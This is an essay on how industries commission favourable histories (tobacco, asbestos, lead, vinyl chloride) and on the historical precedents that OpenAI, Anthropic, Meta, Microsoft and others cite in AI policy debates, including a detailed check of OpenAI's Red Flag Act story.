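Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. No test programme could show this directly. If a system runs for n hours without failing, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 3,400 years for a hundred aircraft flying day and night.

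Downer attributes the confidence to long service with stable designs. Airliners fly for tens of millions of hours a year, and investigators study the crashes. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, so the record of older aircraft is good evidence about new ones. Concorde lacked this evidence because its design was unusual and few airlines flew it. It had no fatal crash in its first 24 years of service, but a single crash in 2000 gave it a worse record per flight than ordinary airliners.

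Even a small change can make past experience misleading. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of a familiar aircraft, but its new flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

AI developers often replace their models within months, and a new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't. If Downer is right, aviation is poor evidence that testing a new model before release can establish that it is safe. Aviation is better evidence for changing models slowly, though a company racing its rivals will find that lesson less attractive.

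One reply is that experience with AI accumulates much faster than it did in aviation. A popular model may have more conversations in a day than an airline has flights in a year, so its developer can find common faults quickly. This works less well for rare failures or for those that appear only when people give the model a new kind of task.

A better reply is that early flying was very dangerous, and that crash investigations and compulsory reporting helped make it safer. AI companies could adopt the same practices now without claiming that their products are as safe as airliners. But learning from crashes was tolerable in aviation because even the worst killed hundreds of people, not millions. How much of aviation's approach suits AI therefore depends on how bad the first serious AI accidents are likely to be, which is one of the main points the two sides dispute.

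## How industries have paid for favourable history

Governments pay for most inquiries into accidents. But when people sue a company over an illness that took decades to develop, the company often pays for its own account of the past, because the case may depend on when the company or the public first learned of the danger. Companies have commissioned histories, hired historians as witnesses, funded attacks on histories that hurt them, and supported scholars who already held a useful view. Any of these can cause *sponsorship bias*, a tendency for research to favour whoever paid for it, even when no one acts dishonestly.

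### Two histories of an asbestos company

*A word from your sponsor?* (Cantor, 2007) compares two books about Turner & Newall, once the largest asbestos company in Britain. Geoffrey Tweedale's *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust* (2000) argued that the company knew about the hazards very early and did less than it might have. Peter Bartrip's *The Way from Dusty Death* (2001), which the industry funded, argued that the company did all it could.

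Cantor found the same split over lead paint. Peter English's *Old Paint* (2001), also written with industry money, portrayed the manufacturers as pioneers of prevention, while Christian Warren's *Brush with Death* (2000) argued that they did too little to make the danger known. According to the AAUP, an association of American professors, a 2003 panel of medical historians ended in a shouting match after a former paid consultant to the lead industry argued that the industry had done nothing wrong before the 1950s.

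Two pairs of books can't show how much the money changed the conclusions. The industry may have chosen authors who already took its side, and the books may disagree partly because they cover different things. Bartrip's subtitle limits his book to the British asbestos industry before the 1970s, but Turner & Newall also owned mines in South Africa. McCulloch and Tweedale argue in *Double Standards* that the leading British companies learned a great deal about asbestos disease but made little attempt to apply that knowledge at those mines, which were uniquely dusty. A history of the British factories could be accurate and still give too kind an impression of the company.

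Some sponsors outside industry also want histories that favour their views. Cantor, who worked as a contract historian at the US National Institutes of Health, describes a physician there who offered to support a history that would help persuade other doctors to accept a new theory of cancer. The physician seemed not to notice any conflict of interest. Cantor decided not to pursue the offer. Cantor adds that critics of commissioned history have said less than they might about such sponsors, or about historians who seek out a sponsor for ideological reasons.

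### "Everybody knew"

For decades, American cigarette companies denied that anyone had proved smoking to be harmful. But in court they also came to argue that everybody had always known the risks and smokers had only themselves to blame. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians*, a 2010 article by the historian Jon Wiener, reports that the industry's law firms set up a committee in 1984 that organized the recruitment of historians and a common body of research for them to use.

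Proctor (2006), in *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, calls the two arguments "common knowledge" and "open controversy". They fit together awkwardly, since it would be odd if ordinary smokers knew that cigarettes caused cancer and the companies that made them did not. Joan Hoff, a defence witness, answered that common knowledge sometimes comes before scientific proof, and gave the example of chicken soup for colds.

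The claim about common knowledge is partly true. In a 1954 Gallup poll, about 90 per cent of people had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer. But people can hear a warning without believing it, especially while the companies deny it. In a 1966 survey, 45 per cent of smokers said that cigarettes definitely or probably did not cause lung cancer, or that they didn't know.

The tobacco companies' lawyers were selective about both evidence and historians. In 2002 Birte Pfleger, a graduate student in California, took a research job at $25 an hour without knowing that it was for a tobacco company's defence. She told Wiener that she found advertisements presenting smoking as glamorous, but that the historian who had hired her wanted only articles saying it was bad for you. In 1985 the lawyers decided not to use Robert Sobel, their only consultant who had published a book on the history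 of cigarettes, because some of his findings conflicted with their case. Richard Abrams, a historian at Berkeley, was tentatively sympathetic to the companies' position on the years after 1965, but asked to see their records before testifying. He refused the job because the lawyers would send him only what they chose.

Other defence research was more even-handed. J. Matthew Gallman, who forwarded a job advertisement to graduate students at the University of Florida, wrote in *Re 'Big Tobacco and the Historians'* in The Nation that the students had clear instructions to copy every newspaper story on tobacco and health, whichever side it helped. Copying every story avoids selecting for one side, but the lawyers still chose newspapers as the source.

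Louis Kyriakoudes, a historian who has testified for smokers, studied the testimony of 18 defence historians in 27 trials. According to The Nation, he concluded that they described a past in which the tobacco industry "all but ceases to exist", because they did not use the companies' internal files. The witnesses usually answered that internal files cannot show what the public knew. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out the files, but it doesn't justify ignoring advertisements, which the public saw every day.

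### Pay and the case for testifying

Historians have earned substantial sums on both sides. The figures below come from Wiener's article and History News Network's *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*, a reprint of Proctor's 2004 article in The Lancet.

| Historian | Worked for | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Ludmerer | Tobacco companies | More than $500,000 over about 15 years |
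| David Sansing | Tobacco companies | More than $500,000 for eight trials |
| Jon Harkness | Tobacco companies | About $300,000 |
| Stephen Ambrose | Tobacco companies | $25,000 for one case in 1994 |
| Robert Proctor | Plaintiffs | About $40,000 a year over 12 years |
| Louis Kyriakoudes | Plaintiffs | $75,000 in 2009 |

Proctor's average adds up to about $480,000, close to what Ludmerer earned. The sides differ more clearly in how many historians they had. History News Network's *Testifying for Tobacco* (2010) reports that Proctor counted 36 who testified for the industry between 1986 and 2005. Wiener counted 40 in 2010, against three for the plaintiffs. These counts exaggerate the imbalance in court, because Proctor alone had testified in 15 cases.

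Proctor complains that the defence historians kept to subjects that helped the companies and could truthfully say, when asked about anything else, that they had not studied it. Proctor does not accuse them of inventing facts, but did find errors. Ludmerer, for example, stated that no credible evidence linked smoking to lung cancer before 1950, which overlooks earlier German studies. Ludmerer, a historian of medical education, had never published on tobacco, and testified that a law firm had drafted his 2002 report "to save me time", though it reflected his views.

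Few of the defence historians would talk to Wiener. Ludmerer said he had hoped the industry would lose, but thought it honourable to stand up for doing history properly. Michael Parrish, who charged $110 an hour for research and $400 an hour at trial, said he hadn't done it only for the money. He had smoked for 20 years before quitting, and felt smokers should take more personal responsibility.

The fullest defence is History News Network's *In Defense of Historians as Expert Witnesses*, by a historian who had consulted in tobacco cases. It argues that an expert witness answers specific questions and leaves the lawyers to decide how to try the case. It also argues that rich defendants have the same right to expert evidence as poor ones, and that historians should not judge people of the 1950s by later standards. The historian recalls testifying truthfully in another trial, even though the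 evidence went against their own financial interest.

These are good reasons for a court to hear such witnesses, since the other side can cross-examine them and call its own, but weaker reasons to rely on their testimony as history. David Rothman, who testified for the plaintiffs in a case about radiation experiments, defended his evidence as sound but thought that appearing in court "is not to do history", because lawyers' questions are so narrow.

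The plaintiffs' side has been selective too. Proctor had emailed a colleague at Florida about the graduate students there, and tobacco lawyers accused him of intimidating them. Wiener wrote in his article that nobody had found anything improper, but he did not mention that a judge had called Proctor's emails "the lowest of the low" for a professor of his standing. A tobacco lawyer pointed out the omission in *Letters* (Grossman and Wiener, 2010), and Wiener replied that the judge had never heard from Proctor and had still refused to bar him from testifying. That is a fair reply, but readers of the original article needed to know about the ruling. When Gallman complained that the article was unbalanced, Wiener agreed.

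Testimony for the tobacco companies probably influenced juries more than the history people read today. KFF Health News' *Some Academics Quietly Take Side Jobs Helping Tobacco Companies In Court* reports Proctor's view that most of these witnesses have never published research on cigarettes, and that many leave the work off their CVs. By contrast, Proctor's *Golden Holocaust* and Allan Brandt's *The Cigarette Century* are standard works by historians who had testified against the industry. Someone looking for lessons from tobacco is therefore likely to start with the plaintiffs' witnesses. Readers should know about these historians' paid work, though the evidence for their main point is strong, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for 50 years.

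### The attack on *Deceit and Denial*

Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner's *Deceit and Denial* (2002) accuses the lead and chemical industries of hiding the dangers of their products. Its chapters on chemicals concern vinyl chloride, a gas that manufacturers used to make plastic and, at one time, to propel hairspray. The book argues that the companies learned in 1973 that low doses caused cancer in animals, and kept this from the public and regulators.

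Lawyers for 20 large companies challenged the book when Markowitz was due to testify for a former chemical worker with liver cancer, according to *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, Wiener's 2005 article in The Nation. They subpoenaed five of the eight scholars who had reviewed the manuscript for its publishers and asked them under oath whether they had checked its more than 1,200 footnotes. Markowitz's questioning lasted five and a half days. The companies also hired Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, who wrote a 41-page critique accusing Markowitz of repeatedly violating the American Historical Association's ethical standards.

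One of Scranton's main charges was that Markowitz had suggested reviewers to the publisher and knew who they were. Many academic presses ask authors for suggestions, and the association's vice president for research told Wiener that he saw no violation of its standards. The publishers also went further than usual by bringing the authors and reviewers together for two days to discuss every chapter, though reviewers may be gentler when the author is in the room.

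Scranton also objected that the book referred to "the industry" when there were only individual companies. Rosner and Markowitz (2009) answer in *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians* that much of their evidence comes from meetings where the companies acted together through a trade association. Their reply is convincing for those meetings, but it doesn't show that every company knew the same things.

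One chapter title, "Evidence of an Illegal Conspiracy by Industry", deserves more criticism because it presents a worry about how something might look as a statement of fact. The phrase comes from a 1973 trade-association document, which warned that a memo "could be construed" as such evidence if the companies did not share what they knew. If Markowitz and Rosner are right that the companies kept quiet, the warning applied to them.

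Scranton told Wiener that these were matters for a court and not yet for public debate. Markowitz and Rosner did reply publicly, writing in History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians* that the industry had "purchased the name and effort" of a fellow historian. By then the book had received excellent reviews, and the dispute brought it more attention. The greater danger may be to future books, because a young historian who hears about five days of questioning may choose another subject.

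Scranton had also worked for asbestos companies. According to Rosner and Markowitz, he gave them a nine-page timeline of technology from the 1930s to the 1960s that did not mention asbestos. When a lawyer asked whether a company should have warned its workers in the 1930s, Scranton replied that "knowing" has several stages, in which scientists identify a problem, argue about how bad it is, work out how to measure it and then look for a remedy. This is a reasonable description of how science develops, but a company doesn't need to wait for a remedy before it tells workers about the problem.

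Rosner and Markowitz have interests of their own. They have testified for plaintiffs in cases about silica, lead and vinyl chloride, and the part of *Deceit and Denial* on lead grew out of work for New York City's lawyers, who were suing the lead industry. They say they refuse cases that would restrict what they can publish or deny them access to the documents. Those conditions protect them from pressure by a client, but the two historians could still sympathise with one. Rosner describes being deeply moved when the family of a worker dying of silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust, thanked him for testifying.

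Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, has criticized them for years. In 2003 he accused them of excusing the actions of labour while condemning those of industry, and of overlooking the higher rates of silicosis in Communist countries. He returned to historians as witnesses in *Narratives & Historians for Hire* (Schachtman, 2010). He has an obvious interest in keeping them away from juries, but the comparison with Communist countries is useful. If silicosis was more common where there were no private owners, the pursuit of profit can't be the whole explanation.

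### How money can bias a field without corrupting anyone

A sponsor can also find researchers who already hold a convenient view and help them do more work. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, explain how this can mislead a whole field even when every researcher in it is honest.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard measured whether patients lived longer, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. The quicker method became standard, even among researchers with no industry money. When Roger Winkle, one of its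 early supporters, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial in 1989 then showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had held his views before the companies paid him. To show that such a disaster doesn't require money to influence anyone's judgement, even unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a computer model:

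1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients actually do well 50 per cent of the time without the drug and 45 per cent of the time with it.
2. The researchers measure success in different ways, so the rates they tend to find vary randomly around the true ones. Some methods make the drug look better than it is.
3. In each round, researchers run between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they think is better. They share the results with colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
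4. A company funds anyone whose method shows the drug succeeding more than 48 per cent of the time. The money pays for extra trials, such as 20 or 100 per round.
5. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives, who copies the method of someone already in the field. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be the one the newcomer copies.

If the rates vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 27 per cent of the researchers, or five out of 20, would qualify for funding. If everyone starts with 75 trials per round, those five run a quarter of all the trials. With 100 extra trials each, they run about 44 per cent, and newcomers become correspondingly more likely to learn their methods. Over many rounds, a method that favours the drug can therefore become the norm.

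In the simulations, even modest funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced their chances further. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company had nobody to select. Variety among researchers usually helps a field catch its mistakes, but here it gives the sponsor more to choose from. This company changes which research gets done, whereas the propagandist in the selective-sharing model passes on existing research.

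Independent funding does not necessarily help. If a public agency rewards the most productive researchers, it will give more money to those the company has already made productive. Holman and Bruner found that the agency does better if it ignores company-funded work when judging productivity.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the agency may not know which work that is, since researchers often fail to disclose their funding. They add that a real company can't know in advance what success rate each researcher's method will show. In their model, the company has to learn this from experience, and it still misleads the field. Giving out some of the money at random seems to counteract the effect. Both models show how such a bias could arise, but they can't establish how often it does.

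Historians could be open to the same kind of selection. From 1987 to 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris ran Project Cosmic to build an international network of scientists and historians. History News Network reports that one recruit, David Musto of Yale, had received about $220,000 by 1991, with another $250,000 approved. Musto was already a leading historian of drugs. The project led to several publications, none of which acknowledged the company's support. The company may have paid Musto to do work he wanted to do anyway, but historians whose work was less useful to it did not get the same help.

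The model differs from historical research because historians don't run repeated trials, and a good book by one person can outweigh a dozen by people with more money. But sponsors can still pay for research assistants, travel and time away from teaching, and historians who publish more will probably train more students. The sponsor in the model doesn't have to be a company. A charity that funded only historians who shared its fears would have a similar effect.

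### How large is sponsorship bias?

The best measurements of how funding affects findings come from medicine. A review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) for Cochrane, which combines the results of medical research, compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

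Fraud or careless work would not easily explain this, because such reviews find that sponsored studies are at least as good as independent ones by the usual measures of quality, according to Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto. The bias may enter earlier, when a company chooses what to compare its drug with and at what dose, or later, when it decides which results to publish. Some of the difference may instead arise because companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work. Comparing trials of similar drugs makes that explanation less likely. Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* reports newer research in which psychiatric drugs looked significantly more effective when the manufacturer was involved in the trial.

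Lundh and colleagues' figure of 1.27 doesn't show how much more likely a sponsored history is to favour its sponsor. They could draw on thousands of studies that tested much the same thing, whether a product worked. There are only a few histories of Turner & Newall, and they don't have a single result that a reviewer can mark as favourable. A historian might praise a company's early research on dust and condemn its treatment of miners in the same book.

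A drug company has to follow rules when it runs a trial, and regulators may examine the data, but no regulator checks a historian's choice of where to begin and end, which archives to use and whom to blame. The bias could therefore be larger in history than in medicine. But historians can often read the same documents as a sponsored author and publish a reply, while few doctors can afford to repeat a large trial. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

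### What the lawsuits made public

Most of what historians know about these arrangements comes from lawsuits. American courts can make a company hand over its internal documents, and the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with 46 states required them to put theirs online. The University of California, San Francisco, now keeps the main collection. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning that smokeless tobacco is not a safe alternative to cigarettes* describes a search of this collection for news reports and anti-tobacco material as well as company memos, since the companies had kept whatever seemed relevant to them.

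Proctor learned from the archive what Philip Morris had budgeted for Musto, which readers of Musto's articles in the early 1990s had no way of knowing.

The tobacco files also contain a rare record of a company using a precedent to serve its own interests. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes how Philip Morris, with advice from lawyers and consultants, sought access to an official committee on less harmful tobacco products. The company pointed out that Canada's expert committees had included industry scientists. The committee invited the tobacco companies to share information, and the companies were satisfied with its report. Because the Canadian precedent was real, only the internal documents show that citing it was part of a plan to influence the committee.

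Asbestos and vinyl chloride have similar stories. Fieldfisher, a law firm that represents victims, describes in *Asbestos News* (2025) a trip to Chase Manhattan Bank in New York in the early 1990s to retrieve Turner & Newall's archive. Markowitz and Rosner found the vinyl chloride papers in a run-down house in Louisiana, where a lawyer with a single client had collected hundreds of thousands of documents. The companies had apparently sent him so many to overwhelm him.

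These archives have their own slant, because lawyers requested the documents to win cases. Schachtman (2020) complains that ToxicDocs, an online archive that Markowitz and Rosner helped to create, lacks the trial testimony of a paid expert witness whom he had watched give wild answers. An archive of millions of pages can still be incomplete, though one missing transcript doesn't show that anyone left it out on purpose.

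Money from the lawsuits has paid for history as well. In *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, Proctor discloses that he has testified for plaintiffs and lists among the article's sponsors the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking group funded by the 1998 settlement. Kyriakoudes has since described the manipulation of history as a key strategy of the tobacco industry. The documents support that description, but they can't show whether the industry was unusual, because most industries have never had to publish their files. People who compare AI companies with tobacco companies are using one of the best-documented cases of corporate deception. An industry that behaved just as badly but was never sued might seem a much more reassuring precedent.

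## Which precedents AI companies choose

No lawsuit has made AI companies' internal files public on the scale of the tobacco archives, so evidence of how they choose precedents comes mostly from what they publish. OpenAI's documents are the most useful because the company has written repeatedly since 2023 about how governments should treat AI, and the precedents it cites have changed.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

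| Date | Precedent | Policy sought | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Nuclear energy and the IAEA | An international authority over the most powerful future systems, with no licences or audits for weaker ones | ChatGPT was six months old and OpenAI was ahead of its rivals |
| January 2025 | Early cars and the Red Flag Act | Voluntary federal testing in exchange for relief from state rules, and public help with infrastructure | It was planning a for-profit restructuring and very large data centres |
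| April 2026 | The Progressive Era and the New Deal | A public wealth fund, stronger safety nets and other economic reforms | It was preparing to sell shares to the public, while many towns opposed data centres |
| June 2026 | No past technology | Compulsory federal testing with no power to block a release, and one national law on the gravest risks | States were passing AI safety laws and Congress was drafting a federal one |
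| July 2026 | Aviation rules, financial standards and the IAEA | An international forum led by the United States | It had agreed to release its next models first to partners approved by the government |

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), chief executive Sam Altman and two co-founders named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as technologies so dangerous that governments can't simply react to events. They expected the world to eventually need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Such a body would have more power than the IAEA, which can inspect nuclear sites but cannot license or close a reactor.

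The founders excluded OpenAI's existing products from this scheme. They compared the risks of those products with the risks of other internet technologies, and argued that companies should be free to develop models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. This suited OpenAI, which sold such models, but it was also proportionate and would have spared small firms and open-source projects. The founders left out the IAEA's failures, however. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* pointed out that North Korea joined the agency in 1974 and left in 1994, and that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology had made it hard for the agency to keep up with inspections.

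OpenAI's *AI in America*, the full text of the Economic Blueprint, used the car as a precedent for two requests. The first was for *preemption*, in which national law overrides state or local law. OpenAI claimed that the federal government had helped the car industry by preempting "a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules", and wanted the same for AI. Companies that volunteered to test their models with national security agencies would be exempt from state rules on the kinds of risk those agencies handled. The second request was for public support for infrastructure, including a "National AI Infrastructure Highway" to connect power and communication grids.

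With the car comparison, OpenAI also suggested who is responsible for accidents. It wrote that the industry builds AI, but "developers and users are the ones behind the wheel." OpenAI did not mention that carmakers spent decades blaming road deaths on bad drivers instead of dangerous designs. It did accept that rules should cover the people who build AI as well as those who use it.

In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi agreed with most of OpenAI's specific requests, especially those about electricity, but objected to the bargain over state laws, which would let a company avoid compulsory rules by joining a voluntary scheme.

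OpenAI also rejected a precedent in the Blueprint, declaring that AI "is not social media" but an infrastructure technology. Senators had cited social media as a warning since their first hearing on AI in 2023, when several regretted that Congress had acted too late on it. Yet OpenAI then promised to protect children, label AI-made content and give people control over their data, all of which respond to familiar complaints about social media. The distinction became harder to defend in September 2025, when OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed of AI-made videos. Social media is probably a better precedent than electricity for a chatbot that a teenager talks to every night, though electricity is probably better for AI that runs a factory.

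OpenAI made its next historical argument, which it described as early and exploratory, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It said that the Progressive Era and the New Deal adapted the social contract to electricity, the combustion engine and mass production through labour protections, safety standards and social safety nets. Gardels quotes the argument at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI had used the combustion engine in 2025 as an example of an industry that officials could help or stunt, but in 2026 used it as an example of an upheaval that required new public institutions. Both accounts fairly describe part of the engine's history.

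The policies had changed too. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital, better benefits or shorter hours for workers, and audits for a few very capable models. But it also includes faster expansion of the electricity grid, which OpenAI needed for its data centres.

Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that critics saw OpenAI's ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Others attacked the comparison with the New Deal. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* called it flattering and misleading, because the New Deal shifted power from capital to labour. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that industry accepted the New Deal only after decades of strikes and bloodshed, and that OpenAI was offering workers a voice without mentioning collective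 bargaining. *Welcome to the Machine*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, made nearly the opposite complaint, since the institute, a free-market think tank, considers many of these reforms failures.

The critics' history is also selective. Some executives did help shape the New Deal. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, for example, sat on the advisory council for what became the Social Security Act. Tech Policy Press describes the new safety nets as "genuinely universal", but Social Security at first excluded farm and domestic workers. Still, most large employers fought the 1935 law that protected collective bargaining, so OpenAI's account leaves out the main conflict.

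Two months later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cited no past technology. It used recent AI laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois as templates, and proposed that Congress adopt their common provisions and then preempt state laws on the same risks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had signed the foreword that told the story of the Red Flag Act. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) again warned against a patchwork of state rules, but did not repeat the story. His request evidently didn't depend on it, though by then he could cite actual AI laws, which are better evidence about AI laws than the Red Flag Act is.

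The nuclear precedent also remained in use. Altman told the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that the world may need something like the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July, he cited the agency again in the Financial Times, along with aviation rules and financial standards, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports.

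But Altman now used a different part of the IAEA's history. In 2023 he and his co-founders had emphasized inspection. The new forum would set standards and assess risks, and would also make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. The IAEA grew out of a similar bargain, in which countries accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Applied to AI, that bargain would help spread the technology that OpenAI sells.

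### Checking the Red Flag Act

OpenAI repeated the story of the Red Flag Act in its web summary of the Blueprint and kept it in a revised edition that February (OpenAI, 2025). In this account, the 1865 Act required someone with a flag to walk ahead of any car and limited cars to 4 mph, so Britain's new car industry suffered while America's flourished.

Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, before Karl Benz patented his car in 1886. The preamble to the *Locomotive Act 1861*, an earlier law in the series, predicts that locomotives will become common on the roads, and deals with tolls for them and the waggons they pulled. Grace's Guide's *1865 Locomotive Act* summarizes the stricter rules that followed, which set speed limits of 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Osborne's short note on the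 Act says that the authorities later applied it to cars.

Parliament had already removed the national requirement for a flag in 1878, according to Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014). Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) adds that the amendment cut the walker's distance to 20 yards and let local authorities insist on a flag. The amendment did not specify the flag's size, so Henry Hewetson, Benz's agent in England, gave his young son a pencil with an inch of red ribbon on it to serve as the flag, which infuriated the police.

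OpenAI is wrong that the law required a flag in front of any car, but someone still had to walk in front. In January 1896, a constable in Kent saw a Benz go by at about 8 mph and set off after it. He told the driver, a Mr Arnold, that three people should have been in charge of the vehicle, with one of them walking in front. The fines and costs came to £4 6s, a lot of money at the time.

Parliament exempted light vehicles from these rules later that year. vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* gives the new limit as 14 mph, or any lower limit set by regulation. The Act also required a lamp after dark and a bell or other warning instrument. Heavy engines remained subject to the old limits, which Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still listed in 1916.

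Popular versions of the story blame the 1865 Act on lobbying by railway and stagecoach companies. The companies had a motive, but that is not evidence that they got the law passed. Parliament also had ordinary reasons to control engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. OpenAI doesn't repeat the lobbying claim. If it is true, the Act is a warning about letting established companies, which now include OpenAI, shape the rules for newcomers.

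The 1896 reform had supporters who stood to profit from it. Harry Lawson, who organized the London to Brighton run that celebrated it, had been buying up car patents and selling shares in car companies.

It is harder to tell whether the law stunted the British industry. It probably discouraged some inventors and buyers, especially in the decade after Benz's patent, and it may have held back lighter steam vehicles before that. But regulating drivers early didn't keep France from leading the industry. Paris introduced compulsory driving certificates in 1893, and France made more cars than any other country until about 1904.

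The size of the American market only partly explains why the United States made so many more vehicles than Britain. In 1913, American factories made about 485,000 and British ones about 34,000. The United States had roughly twice as many people, which still leaves a sevenfold gap per head. Long distances, prosperous farmers and Ford's mass production all helped to create that gap. The walking-pace rule had ended 17 years earlier, so it can explain little of the gap directly, although an early setback might have had lasting effects. Britain overtook France as Europe's largest carmaker in the early 1930s, so any damage was not permanent.

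OpenAI's account of America gets the order of events wrong. Ford introduced its moving assembly line in 1913, and by 1916, when Congress passed its first general law to help states pay for roads, Americans already owned more than three million cars. The numbered national routes came in 1926 and the interstate highways after 1956. National highways helped the industry keep growing, but they came too late to have cleared the way for mass production.

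The claim about preemption is weaker still. Connecticut passed a statewide speed limit for cars in 1901, other states wrote their own laws, and the states still license drivers and register cars. America became the centre of the world's car industry under the kind of patchwork of state laws that OpenAI says would endanger the country's lead in AI. Not every city welcomed the car, either. In 1923, Cincinnati voted on whether to require devices that would hold cars below 25 mph, and voters rejected the proposal after the local motor trade campaigned against it.

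The history of cars contains a good precedent for what OpenAI came to support in 2026. In the 1920s, a national conference of officials, safety groups and industry representatives produced a model traffic code for states to copy. The code made state laws more alike without taking away the states' powers. Lehane similarly advises states to pass AI laws that mirror one another, although Lehane sees this as a step towards a federal law.

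The part of the Red Flag story that holds up is that Parliament made rules for one machine, and those rules then applied to a very different machine for a decade. The same could happen with AI. A law that covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power might miss small models that become dangerous, or burden large ones that turn out to be harmless. That is a good reason to state a law's purpose clearly and review it often, but not a reason to delay legislation.

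### Other companies and investors

In a November 2025 television interview, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used a much less flattering precedent, warning that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and did not say so. On its face, this comparison goes against Anthropic's interest, because juries and legislatures have made those industries pay heavily.

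Warning about a cover-up may also help Anthropic, because a company that does so appears to be one that would never take part in one, and candour is a large part of how Anthropic distinguishes itself from its rivals. Disclosure can also protect a company in court. American cigarette packets have carried health warnings since 1966, which later helped tobacco companies to argue that everybody knew the risks. An AI company that publishes long lists of dangers could one day argue that its customers knew them too.

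In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both groups work inside the firm they are checking, but bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. Anthropic's arrangement is more open in one respect, because METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can require only narrow redactions, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

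Bank examination has also failed. Federal Reserve examiners found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time. AI evaluators who can publish their findings but cannot order changes might also see the weaknesses they find go unfixed.

Amodei and Altman both cite aviation, but Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, while Altman cites global aviation safety rules. The United Nations agency responsible for those rules sets standards but leaves certification to national governments. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals of June 2026. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release, while under OpenAI's, the federal evaluator could only recommend changes, and a developer could proceed with a release if the evaluation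 missed its deadline.

In 2023 Microsoft drew on engineering precedents when it proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, comparing them to the brakes on lifts, school buses and fast trains. It also suggested that such AI should run only in licensed data centres. Microsoft would have needed licences, but as one of the largest owners of data centres it could have expected more business from customers who had no licensed data centres of their own.

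Meta's favourite precedent has been Linux, the free operating system. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recalled how companies had once developed their own closed versions of Unix, an older system, before Linux became the standard. He expected AI to develop in the same way, and acknowledged that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not make its money from selling access to models.

Linux is good evidence that shared software can become reliable and popular. It is weaker evidence about safety, because most Linux users want to install a fix when someone finds a flaw. Someone who downloads an AI model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly as AI approached superintelligence. Safety concerns could explain this new caution, but so could the rising cost of giving models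 away.

In a 2023 essay, the venture investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has backed many AI companies, described fear of AI as a moral panic like those that had greeted electric light, cars and radio. His examples are supposed false alarms, so they have the opposite slant to the European Environment Agency's collection of missed warnings. They leave out asbestos and leaded petrol, and they include cars, which have since killed millions of people. Andreessen conceded that a panic can accompany a real danger, but that concession removes most of the precedent's value as evidence. If panics accompany both dangerous and harmless technologies, the public can learn little from a panic about which kind AI is.

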